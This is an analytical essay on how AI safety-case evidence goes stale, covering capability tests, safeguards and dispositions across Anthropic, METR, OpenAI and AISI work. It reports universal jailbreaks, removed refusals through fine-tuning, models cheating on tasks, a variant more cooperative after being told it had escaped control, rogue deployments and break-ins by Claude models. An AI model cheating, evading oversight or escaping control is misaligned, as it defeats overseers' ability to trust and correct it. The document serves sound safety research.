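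By this logic, Opus 4's result in the planning trial is a minimum for Opus 4.6. People using Opus 4 scored 63% on average, against 25% for the control group. That ratio is below Anthropic's threshold, but a stronger model could be above it, and Anthropic doesn't claim to have ruled this out. Another trial would not have changed its decision, because it already puts classifiers on every model whose general capabilities match or exceed Opus 4's. It runs the trial only on weaker models, where the result could affect which safeguards it applies.

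This is a sensible way to spend a testing budget, but the harm from someone jailbreaking Opus 4.6 depends on how much the model can help them, and the trial gives only a minimum for that.

A general ranking of models isn't enough to apply the rule. On the first virology task, Sonnet 4.5 outscored Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 outscored Sonnet 4, although Anthropic considers the lower-scoring model more capable overall in both cases. Using the highest score in a group avoids this problem, because if that score is below the threshold, every model in the group that took the test is below it too. The method can't cover a model that never took the test, and the table gives no planning-trial result for Haiku 4.5.

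A reassuring result is safer to reuse when it falls well below the threshold. Sonnet 4's users scored 42% in the planning trial, give or take 11 points. Even at 53%, the top of that range, they would have scored only 2.1 times as high as the control group, so a slightly stronger model would probably stay below the threshold too. The range for Opus 4's users reached 76%, or 3.0 times the control group's score, so the trial did not clearly show that Opus 4 itself was below the threshold.

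Inherited safeguard levels are least reliable when the parent model is close to a capability threshold. In February, Haiku 4.5 was the most capable model that Anthropic's customers had fine-tuned, and its score of 0.76 on the first virology task was just under the threshold. Further training on laboratory material might push a fine-tuned version over it. Anthropic filters the data that customers submit and checks that the new version still refuses harmful requests, but the refusal check doesn't measure whether the model has become better at virology. The company lists the abilities of these versions as "presumably similar" to the parent's, an assumption that is probably true of most of them, and few people use each one.

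### The same model with different safeguards

Test results for safeguards depend on the safeguards as well as the model. They carry over to a new model only if the safeguards stay the same, the new model responds as the old one did to requests that get past them, and the safeguards run everywhere people use the new model.

Safeguards can change unevenly between versions of a model. Using attacks that an expert had put together, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, which included chemical weapons and hacking, they found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. Random combinations of attacks produced more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5.

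Anyone who applied the old biology result to Grok 4.5 would have underestimated its biology safeguards. It would have been more dangerous to assume from the improvement in biology that the model was better protected in general, because that would have meant overestimating its other safeguards. Reusing old results would have worked for two other companies, but nobody could have known that without testing their new models. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or the models that followed them.

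Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the opposite case, because they have the same parameters but different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair states which model each test used. Mythos 5 is far better than the older Opus 4.8 at developing exploits, but Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests because its classifiers detect hacking requests and pass them to Opus 4.8.

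Judging how much help with hacking an ordinary Fable 5 user can get therefore requires test results for Opus 4.8, which stop applying if Anthropic chooses a different fallback model. Judging what an attacker could get by fooling the classifiers requires the results for Mythos 5.

A fix may also apply to only one product. Anthropic found that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors, and largely fixed this by changing the standing instructions on its own site, claude.ai. Companies that build products on the model can write their own instructions, so a good result on claude.ai doesn't show that those products are safe. The same problem was more serious on the contractor platforms where Anthropic's biological classifiers were off for eleven months.

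### Experience with earlier models

Test results about dispositions are harder to carry over because models don't form a simple ranking from worse to better behaved. The developer needs to argue that the two models were trained similarly enough to behave alike.

Anthropic has relied on such arguments in its reports on sabotage, which it defines as autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the models in use in summer 2025 posed very little risk of this kind. They also argued that the conclusion would apply to future models within a stated scope, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes.

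Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 argues from experience with earlier models. People had used Opus 4.5 and its predecessors very widely, sometimes in high-stakes work. If any of those models had been consistently pursuing dangerous goals, somebody would probably have seen warning signs, but nobody had. Anthropic's training methods therefore tend to produce models without such goals. Opus 4.6 resembled Opus 4.5 in training and ability, so it probably had no such goals either.

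Anthropic warns that inferring a new model's safety from its predecessor's record is "not a fully general form of argument" and can't show in advance that all the company's future models will be safe. The inference requires a predecessor that had similar training, isn't dramatically less capable, and has a clean record despite close scrutiny. Even then, someone could have tampered with the new model's training data, or an earlier model could have been careful enough to hide its goals for months.

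METR, which had seen confidential details of the training, thought Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 differed too much for the earlier model's behaviour to provide strong assurance about the later one. It wanted experimental evidence, such as earlier cases where similar changes in scale and training had made little difference to behaviour. METR classed this as a minor issue and mostly agreed that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals. When it updated its review, it dropped several other objections but kept this one.

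METR's tests give some reason to doubt that findings about Opus 4.5 carry over to Opus 4.6. While measuring the models' time horizons, METR found 5 runs in which Opus 4.5 cheated and 19 in which Opus 4.6 did. On a separate set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs, probably over twice as often as Opus 4.5. METR warns that the comparisons aren't rigorous, partly because it used different infrastructure and different ways of detecting cheating. Cheating on a programming task is also very different from pursuing a secret goal. But if the difference is real, the tendency to cheat increased considerably between two models that Anthropic considered similar.

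Anthropic also writes in the sabotage report that it had scaled up reinforcement learning "by a large factor", which is hard to reconcile with the claim of similar training. The company could test the argument on its past models by predicting each one's behaviour from its predecessor's and checking how often the predictions were right. That would show how much similarity is enough for results to carry over, which the two sides now judge by intuition.

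A model's clean record probably becomes weaker evidence about its successor as models improve. Anthropic gave such evidence less weight than before in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than between previous releases. The older models' clean records were informative partly because those models were too weak to hide bad goals reliably over so much use. If a later model could hide them, its clean record would be less reassuring about the model after it.

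The risk can change even if a disposition carries over perfectly. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was the best-behaved model it had released, yet rated it riskier than its predecessors because it was more capable and worked with less supervision, so the same misbehavior could do more damage.

### How large a change calls for new tests?

In the February report, Anthropic listed changes that would cast doubt on whether its sabotage assessment applies to a new model. Nearly every newly fine-tuned model in broad use needs at least a partial repeat of the behavioural tests. The exception is a small patch that uses less than 5% of the computing used to fine-tune the parent model and that Anthropic has good reason to expect won't substantially change the relevant behaviour.

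The second condition matters more than the first. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code changed its behaviour widely, but probably took a tiny fraction of the computing used for its original fine-tuning. A limit on computing can't be used to tell such an update from a harmless patch.

Anthropic tested two lightly fine-tuned variants, one of which was a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for American government users, trained to refuse less in classified work. The company assumed that evidence about the original model's abilities and, to a lesser extent, its internal workings still applied, and repeated only the automated tests of behaviour. The variant scored about the same as the original on deception and sabotage, but it helped with some kinds of misuse that Anthropic had not meant to allow.

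The other was a version that rarely refuses requests, which Anthropic uses mainly for safety testing. It showed no clear signs of deliberately failing tests, but it was significantly more willing to cooperate when told in its instructions that it had already copied itself out of the company's control. Most of the parent's results seem to have carried over to both variants, but the exceptions included behavior other than the refusals Anthropic had set out to change.

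Anthropic's list also covers larger steps, such as a model with at least five times as much reinforcement learning, measured in training episodes, as the previous widely used model. Two successive fourfold increases would not meet this condition, even though together they make a sixteenfold increase. Another condition might cover this case, since it compares a new model's reasoning with that of Opus 4.6. Measuring every change from the last fully tested model would be safer.

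### What a change log should record

The Anthropic system card for Fable 5 opens with a change log. Two days after release, Anthropic recorded that it had changed a safeguard against using the model to build rival AI systems. The safeguard now passed such requests to an Opus model. The company marked the passages in the card that still discussed the first version of the safeguard. Two weeks later, it corrected the summary's rating of misalignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the card. Without that entry, someone comparing the two versions of the card might have thought the risk had fallen.

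To let readers work out which results still apply, a log would need more than this:

| What to record | What a reader could tell from it |
|---|---|
| The exact version that took each test, including tests borrowed from another model | Whether an ability result is a measurement, a minimum or a maximum |
| The purpose and size of each training change, with a running total since the last full test | Whether evidence about dispositions needs renewal |
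| The version of each safeguard, any fallback model, and every product where the safeguard runs | Whether a jailbreak test covers the product in question |
| New tools, new permissions and new groups of users | Whether tests covered the current use |
| Errors found in a test, and every model or threshold that relied on it | Which other conclusions need checking |
| The last day that the assessment covers | Whether it includes a recent release or incident |

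Exact model names matter because they are easy to mix up. In the February report, Anthropic introduces its low-refusal variant as a version of Opus 4.5, then calls it a version of Opus 4.6 in the next heading. A report's cutoff date matters too. The Next Web reports that Anthropic published its August risk report on the 14th but covered events only up to July 15, so a reader can't assume that the assessment includes a model released between those dates.

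An error in one model's test results can also distort assessments of later models. Anthropic told METR privately about problems with its own experiments on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed, and said that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at this than reported. One of Anthropic's warning signs is a new method that lets a model fail such tests less than half as often as Opus 4.6. Suppose Opus 4.6's reported failure rate was 60% and its true rate was 80%. The warning should come when the failure rate falls below 40%, but anyone using the reported figure would wait until it fell below 30%.

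Companies will be reluctant to publish some of this. Before METR published its review, it reworded one objection to reveal less about how Anthropic's training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A developer could publish only whether a change had exceeded a stated limit and have an outside reviewer check the exact figures.

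## How can one safety argument rest on evidence that expires at different times?

A few months after release, some of the evidence in a safety case is recent and some is stale. One stale piece of evidence may invalidate the whole case or make no immediate difference, depending on how the developer has combined it with the rest.

### Arguments that need every leg

An argument that appears to be only about safeguards can depend on all three kinds of evidence. Clymer and colleagues wrote such an argument for an assistant that could give a novice real help in making a dangerous pathogen, so its developer can't argue that it lacks the ability. The argument still depends on a claim about capability limits, that the assistant could do harm on the relevant scale only by helping novices in this way. It also depends on red-team results showing that the safeguards hold, and on the assistant behaving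 in those tests as it does in use. If it refused only requests that looked like tests, the safeguards would seem stronger than they are.

That last claim is about dispositions, but it rests partly on another capability limit. Clymer and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. A more capable model might be able to, and the red-team results would then be weaker evidence even if nobody had found a new jailbreak.

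A safety argument that needs every piece of its evidence holds only until the first piece expires. On average, that happens sooner than the shortest-lived piece would expire by itself, because one of the others may expire first.

### Arguments that need only one

The developer of the imaginary hospital-hacking model might claim that the model lacks the ability, that safeguards would stop anyone from using it to hack hospitals, and that the model would behave well in any case. If each claim is enough by itself, the argument holds until all three have failed.

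METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) used a similar structure to study agents that four AI companies were running internally. One danger was a rogue deployment, in which an AI runs without the company's permission. According to URIBurner's summary, *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them highly robust. Removing the means, the motive or the opportunity would prevent a rogue deployment, and these correspond roughly to capability, disposition and safeguards.

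This structure can lose its backup without anyone noticing. If the safeguards fail while the model still lacks the dangerous ability, no harm follows and the claim that the risk is low stays true. The developer learns of the failure only if it tests the safeguards, or when the model turns out to have the ability and no other protection remains. Anthropic's biological classifiers were off on its contractor platforms for eleven months, and no visible harm drew attention to the gap.

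Clymer and colleagues include a claim in their safety argument that the safeguards will stay in place. They support it with the developer's procedures and the judgement that no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. The contractor platforms show that a developer can also remove safeguards by accident.

Real cases mix the two structures. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report claims that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects everything it does and that the company doesn't know about. It also claims that if such misalignment existed, the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. If either claim is wrong, the other still gives the safety argument some support. Both depend on a third claim, that Anthropic has considered the right threats, so neither can make up for an error in that one.

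### Different dangers, different legs

Evidence that helps rule out one danger may be useless for another. When a criminal uses a model to break into a company's network, it hardly helps that the model has no bad goals of its own, because the criminal supplies the motive. The model's tendency to refuse such requests does help, but it counts as a safeguard. The strongest models are already so capable of cyberattacks that a safety argument can no longer rest on their capability limits, so it depends almost entirely on safeguards.

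A safety argument about sabotage by the model itself relies on the model's limited ability to do harm unnoticed, on its dispositions, and on safeguards such as monitoring and restricted permissions. These safeguards differ from those against misuse by customers, because filters on questions about toxins do nothing to stop a model that tampers with safety research inside the company.

If the danger is that a developer automates AI research too quickly, the safety argument rests almost entirely on evidence of capability limits, because the developer wants the research done and a well-behaved model would help. That evidence has been getting weaker. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities, and could not get one. The model solved some tasks that no public model in METR's earlier tests had solved. METR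 still thought it likely that Mythos 5 couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, because it had seen the model misread nuanced instructions and choose poor measures of success, and because the results fitted the existing trend.

As of September 23, METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks where a program can check the answer. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research, but thought it unlikely. These observations were almost seven weeks old when Anthropic released the model in November.

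The case that the risk of sabotage is low also rests mostly on the models' limited capabilities. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. The three METR researchers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

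The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither. After reading examples that the public version left out, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. A member of the public who read "low" would therefore probably have overestimated the safety margin behind that rating.

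A "low" risk rating looks the same whether it rests on three strong lines of evidence or only one. A developer could show the difference by publishing the rating it would give if each line of evidence in turn proved worthless. For sabotage, the METR review suggests that the rating would rise most without the evidence of limited capability, which each new generation of models weakens.

### A worked example

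An invented example shows how quickly a reserve can disappear. Suppose any one of three legs is enough for safety, and each starts with a 95% chance of being valid. The capability-limit evidence has a mean life of 12 months and the safeguard evidence a mean life of 2 months. The developer updates the model once a month, and each update leaves the disposition evidence with 95% of its previous force. After t months, the chances that the legs are still valid are:

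capability limits = 0.95 × e^(−t/12)

safeguards = 0.95 × e^(−t/2)

dispositions = 0.95 × 0.95^t

Multiplying the three gives the chance that all are valid. Subtracting each from 1 and multiplying the results gives the chance that all have failed.

| Months since release | Capability limits | Safeguards | Dispositions | All three valid | All three failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 86% | 0.0125% |
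| 1 | 87% | 58% | 90% | 45% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 74% | 21% | 81% | 13% | 3.8% |
| 6 | 58% | 5% | 70% | 2% | 12% |
| 12 | 35% | 0.2% | 51% | 0.04% | 32% |

A safety argument that needed every line of evidence to hold would be more likely wrong than right after a month. One that needs only a single line is far more likely to remain sound, but the chance that none of its evidence still holds rises almost a thousandfold in six months.

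The safeguards decay fastest. If the developer renews them every month, the chance that they still hold is 58% just before each renewal and 95% just after. At six months, the chance that all three legs have failed is then about 5.4% just before a renewal and 0.6% just after.

Repairing a safeguard strengthens it, but a new capability test only shows whether the old claim about the model's limits still holds. Suppose the developer runs a perfectly reliable test at six months, just before it renews the safeguards. If the claim still holds (a 58% chance), the capability leg is sound and the case stands. If it doesn't (42%), the case rests on the other two legs, and there is about a 13% chance that both have failed. Averaged over the two outcomes, the chance that the whole case has failed is still 5.4%, but the developer learns which situation it is in while there is time to respond.

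This multiplication assumes that the legs fail independently, which may be badly wrong. A model that recognises tests could hide both its capabilities and its dispositions, and a single update could undermine all three legs. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, which would undermine the capability and disposition legs at once.

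Shared causes of failure matter most when the calculated risk is smallest. If the example also includes a 1% chance that one mistake invalidated all three legs from the start, the chance of total failure at release rises from 0.0125% to about 1%, or 80 times as high, while the six-month figure rises only from 12% to 13%. A developer that cites three independent layers on the day of release is therefore relying heavily on their independence.

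Even if all the legs fail, a disaster happens only if someone, or the model itself, causes one. Buhl and colleagues give a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people as an example of unacceptable risk. To stay below that level in the example, the yearly chance of such an event once all the legs had failed would have to be below about 1 in 1,250 at release, and below about 1 in 1.2 million after six months without renewal. Three legs at 95% therefore fall far short of that standard unless the disaster is already very unlikely for other reasons.

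### Acting a month early

A developer that waits until the risk crosses its limit has waited too long, because the repair takes time. Clymer and colleagues build this delay into a rule for safeguards:

1. Before release, test the model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards, and release it only if the estimated risk is below the limit.
2. Keep a red team working for as long as people use the model, with months to spend on an attack if it needs them.
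3. Estimate how high the risk could rise over the next month if the safeguards suddenly stopped working.
4. If that forecast is above the limit, strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the month is over.

The month represents the **response time**, which is how long it takes after a leg fails for the developer to notice and restore safety. Clymer and colleagues call their choice of a month arbitrary, and a developer would have to use its own figure.

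It may seem odd that the risk could stay below the limit for a month after the safeguards have failed completely. The explanation is that the feared project takes a long time. Clymer and colleagues multiply the number of attempts per year by the damage from a success and by the average chance of success, which depends on how long each person keeps trying. Safeguards stretch the time that a given amount of progress takes:

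time with safeguards = r / Q + E(r)

Here r is the number of dangerous requests the person needs answered, Q is the number they would make per day with an unguarded model, and E(r) is the time they spend getting round the safeguards. In an invented example, a person who needs 90 answers and makes three requests a day would finish in 30 days with an unguarded model. If evasion adds 60 days, the project takes 90 days, and many people will have given up by then. A universal jailbreak cuts the remaining evasion time to about zero, but people in the middle of a project still have to finish it.

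Clymer and colleagues simulated the release of a universal jailbreak partway through a model's deployment. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit, so a one-month response was fast enough. They assumed that news of the jailbreak wouldn't attract more attackers, which seems optimistic for a method that spreads on social media.

The rule doesn't work for harm that takes only a few days. Clymer and colleagues leave those cases open, and hacking is probably one of them. In these cases the developer needs automatic protection, such as a second classifier or a block, because people won't be able to respond in time.

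A month may also be far too short for a developer to notice the failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four break-ins by Claude models, one of which happened in January but was found only in August. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access, which staff found while assembling material for METR. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. That result is reassuring about the number of incidents, but Anthropic still took seven months to find the January one.

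Clymer and colleagues apply their rule only to safeguards against misuse. The rule could cover all three legs, although they don't propose this. The developer would estimate a response time for each leg, forecast the chance of total failure that far ahead, and act when the forecast crossed the limit, even if the current estimate was still below it.

Suppose the limit in the worked example is a 5% chance that all three legs have failed, and nobody renews the evidence. The chance is 3.8% after three months and 6.3% after four. With a response time of one month, the developer must act at the end of month three. With a response time of three months, it must act by the end of the first month, when the chance is 0.5%. With a response time of seven months, the forecast on release day for seven months ahead is about 15%, so the developer shouldn't release the model without a plan to renew its evidence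 or find failures faster.

The extension matters most for capability limits, because a developer can't restore that part of the argument for a model people are already using and can only have another part ready to replace it. In the earlier illustration, falling token prices lengthened a model's time horizon on hacking tasks from two hours to 4.9 hours after a year, and to roughly the eight-hour danger line after eighteen months. If new safeguards take six months to build and test, work on them has to begin by the time the horizon reaches 4.9 hours.

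An 80% price cut, like the one for GPT-5.6 Luna, would disrupt that schedule because it would multiply the horizon by 2.85 in a day. To allow for one such cut as well as six months of work, the developer would have to start when the horizon was 1.8 hours, which is shorter than the model's horizon at release. The developer should therefore have finished testing the safeguards before releasing the model.

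Another reason to test safeguards early is that a hole in a new safeguard does no harm while the model can't do the dangerous task, so the red team can take months to find it. Once the model can do the task, any hole can do harm from the first day. According to the METR reviewers, Anthropic is approaching this position with misalignment, because capability limits that better models will remove were keeping the risk low, and the monitoring and alignment evidence that would have to take their place was not yet convincing.

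### Repairs that weaken other evidence

A developer can renew one part of a safety argument in a way that makes another part go out of date. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer updates the assistant and its classifiers every 24 hours, adding newly discovered jailbreaks to their training data. Quick repairs reduce the share of time that attackers have a working jailbreak. But people then use a slightly different assistant each day, while the evidence that it behaves in use as it did in testing comes from an older version.

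Retraining a separate classifier doesn't change the main model, so the evidence about the model's abilities and dispositions is unaffected. Retraining the model itself requires new disposition tests. If every daily patch weakened the disposition evidence as much as a monthly update does in the worked example, that leg would fall from 95% to 20% within a month. Most patches are surely less disruptive, but the experiment that fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code shows why a developer can't assume that any given one is.

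Monthly safeguard renewals also help less if they involve retraining the model, because each one then counts as an additional update. In the worked example, the chance that all three legs have failed just before the sixth renewal would be 8.3%, compared with 5.4% if the developer had changed only a classifier and 12% if it had made no renewals. Testing dispositions again after each renewal could bring the 8.3% back down to 5.4%, provided the results were good.

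If a new classifier sends more requests to a fallback model, as Fable 5's replacement classifier did, the developer also has to check the fallback model's results, but it doesn't have to repeat the disposition tests on the main model.

The dependence also runs the other way. Training a model to stop cheating on programming tasks may also change its refusals, which are part of the safeguards, so the developer then needs to repeat at least some of the red-teaming. Capability tests with better elicitation usually don't create this problem, because testers can run them on a copy without changing the public version.

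A repair can undermine the test meant to check it. If the developer trains a classifier on the red team's prompts and then tests it with similar prompts, a good score may show only that the classifier has learned those prompts. Clymer and colleagues guard against this by allowing training on red-team requests only through the patching process that would also run in public use.

These interactions suggest a sensible order for the work. A developer can deal with urgent jailbreaks by changing classifiers, and save changes to the model itself for a scheduled update. After that update, it can test dispositions before red-teaming the complete system, because a bad result on dispositions might require more training, and the developer would then have to repeat any red-teaming it had already done.

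### Planning without reliable rates

Nobody knows how long any real leg of the argument lasts on average, and the results depend heavily on this. The next table shows the results under different invented assumptions, with the safeguard evidence renewed monthly in every row.

| Assumptions | Mean life of capability limits | Mean life of safeguards | Force dispositions keep at each update | All three failed at six months, just before a renewal | When the 5% limit is crossed |
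|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 6 months | half a month | 90% | 28% | within 2 months |
| Original | 12 months | 2 months | 95% | 5.4% | in the sixth month |
| Optimistic | 24 months | 6 months | 98% | 0.8% | after about 23 months |

None of these assumptions is absurd, yet they give answers from two months to nearly two years. A cautious developer would plan for the pessimistic row until evidence ruled it out. This can be burdensome, and Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative tests raise false alarms, but it gives the developer a reason to measure the rate that matters most. In this example, raising the safeguards' mean life from half a month to two months, with every other assumption still pessimistic, cuts the six-month figure from 28% to about 14%.

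The exponential curve may also be wrong. It assumes that each part of the argument is equally likely to fail in any month, but jailbreaks, price cuts and new attack methods come in bursts. If a part fails overnight, a review scheduled for three months later will catch it too late.

Triggers are a better answer to sudden failures. A trigger is an event, chosen in advance, that obliges the developer to look at a leg again whatever the date. The allowance for better prompting and scaffolds in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues works this way, and a second allowance covers further training, measured as a share of the original training compute. Other triggers would suit the other legs:

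| Leg | Events that could trigger a review | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limits | A large price cut, a better public scaffold, or a test the model used to fail and now passes | Switch on safeguards that the developer has already tested |
| Safeguards | A public universal jailbreak, a sharp fall in the red team's hours, or a product found running without its classifiers | Block the whole subject, send requests to a weaker model, or suspend access |
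| Dispositions | An update, a new tool or type of customer, or a serious incident | Return to the last tested version, or require a person to approve each action |

A trigger works only if the developer can tell when it has gone off. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If so, the trigger had gone off without anyone recognising it. People can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold such as "can speed up research a great deal", but not about whether there has been a price cut or a new model version. A review date is therefore useful as well, because it ensures that each part of the argument is re-examined even if no trigger appears to have gone off. Laws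 and company policies mostly set review dates.

A harder objection is that putting numbers on these matters gives a false impression of knowledge. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to bound the risk with confidence even over a few months. Cotra also thinks that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that outside investigators would do better to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

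The objection is strongest for dispositions. No one could defend the worked example's figure of 70% for a real model, and a developer that put such a figure in a safety case would deserve suspicion. The objection is weaker for the capability limits of a model that has already been released. Cotra's uncertainty about the coming months is largely about whether self-improving AI will suddenly produce much more powerful systems, which would be new models needing their own evidence. For an existing model, testers can already measure how the success rate changes with a larger budget.

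Verbal estimates don't entirely solve the problem either. Anthropic's risk report uses phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", which avoid false precision, but a reader can't tell how much the conclusion should change when one of them moves by a step. A rough range, with the reasons for it, would be more informative. The example's most useful results also don't depend on exact figures: the reserve shrinks fastest where nobody is renewing it, shared causes do the most damage when the risk looks smallest, and a slow response has to start early.

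A safety argument that includes dates and numbers can still become what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", an exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion. A developer might reset the review date every quarter without running a new test. Requiring developers to cite a new result that justifies each extension would make this harder.

If the forecasts and triggers all fail, the developer needs a fallback it can use without knowing why they failed. Clymer and colleagues recommend rehearsing the response before release, so that staff know they can carry it out within the time allowed. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 showed that a company can withdraw a hosted model quickly. But a government order prompted the suspension, so it is little evidence that Anthropic would have acted voluntarily.

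That willingness is part of the evidence. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic's revised safety policy abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. An optional fallback supports a safety case less than a binding one, though a company may well need room for judgement in situations it didn't foresee. If there is a one-in-five chance that the company would hesitate for too long, the fallback leaves a fifth of the risk it was meant to remove.

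## What changes when anyone can download the model?

Anthropic could take Claude Fable 5 offline and repair its safeguards, but a developer that has published a model's parameters can't do this. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that such a developer can stop offering the download, which slows the spread, or publish a safer version and hope that people switch. Copies people have already downloaded keep working as before.

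A later test of an open-weight model can show that the original evidence no longer holds, but the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. People can apply every new scaffold and training method to those copies, and take advantage of falling computing prices. The developer therefore has to judge before release whether the evidence will hold for as long as the model is useful to anyone who might misuse it.

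A hosted model that is stolen is in the same position as one with open weights. The thief can run it without classifiers, retrain it, and keep using it after the company withdraws the original. Fewer people have a stolen copy at first, but it may be more dangerous than any open model, because the most capable models have closed weights. The company may not know about the theft. An argument that safeguards make a hosted model safe therefore also depends on nobody stealing it.

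### Fine-tuning the model before an attacker can

Before releasing an open model, a developer can try to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. OpenAI did this before it released the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether someone could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking. In biology, High means a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

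In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) modified an open-weight model as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker was a skilled group that could spend more than a million dollars on computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its other abilities. Then they trained one version to solve biology problems using a web browser, and another on 264 hacking exercises.

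The biology training raised scores considerably, partly because the model had stopped refusing. Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On tests from outside OpenAI, the two did about equally well. OpenAI had treated another model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology a month earlier, so o3 may not have been far below the High threshold.

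The hacking training made little difference. In five simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored zero without hints. Wallace and colleagues tried other forms of elicitation, such as having the model propose several next steps and pick the best, but none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve three quarters of them. They thought that many attempts might be practical for a well-funded group searching open-source code for flaws, but would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

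The test is good evidence about attackers in 2025, few of whom could have matched OpenAI's training methods, but weaker evidence about later attackers. Wallace and colleagues used simple scaffolds and acknowledged that the model might perform better with better scaffolds, or with further training on the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of the hacking failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits or abandoning promising approaches too early. Someone might fix those weaknesses with a better scaffold or new training methods without knowing much about hacking.

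Anyone with enough money could repeat the experiment on gpt-oss with 2026 methods. Defenders would learn of the danger from a bad result, but OpenAI could no longer withdraw the model. An open model therefore needs a larger safety buffer between its tested ability and the dangerous level than a hosted model, whose developer can add safeguards when it reaches that level.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

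Classifiers and account checks don't protect an open model, because anyone running a copy can leave them out. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's trained refusals. Some developers have added training meant to resist this, but AISI reports that attackers can undo that training within minutes, using a few dozen examples. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a task in AISI's hacking tests, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

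A more promising safeguard is to filter the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Protein language models learn patterns in the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as chatbots learn patterns in text. Their developers usually publish the weights, and some have relied on filtering as the main safeguard.

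The researchers, several of them from AISI, trained models of five sizes from scratch, with and without viral proteins in the training data. One test was to predict which mutations would make a protein work better or worse, scored by how closely the predicted ranking matched laboratory results, with 1 meaning a perfect match. On viral proteins, the largest model scored 0.196 higher than the smallest when the training data included them, but only 0.071 higher when they were filtered out. On other proteins, the difference was about 0.23 either way, so the filter limited the models' ability with viral proteins, as intended, with little effect on their ability with other proteins.

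Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins until they matched the unfiltered ones. The table shows the cost for the basic task of predicting hidden parts of a viral protein. An exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations. The dollar figures for the smaller models are based on the researchers' rate for the largest.

| Model size (parameters) | Computing needed to restore the ability | Approximate cost |
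|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 exaFLOPs | under 15 cents |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 exaFLOPs | $47 to $79 |

AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes data filtering as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". At every model size, restoring the lost ability took less than 0.5% as much data as the original training.

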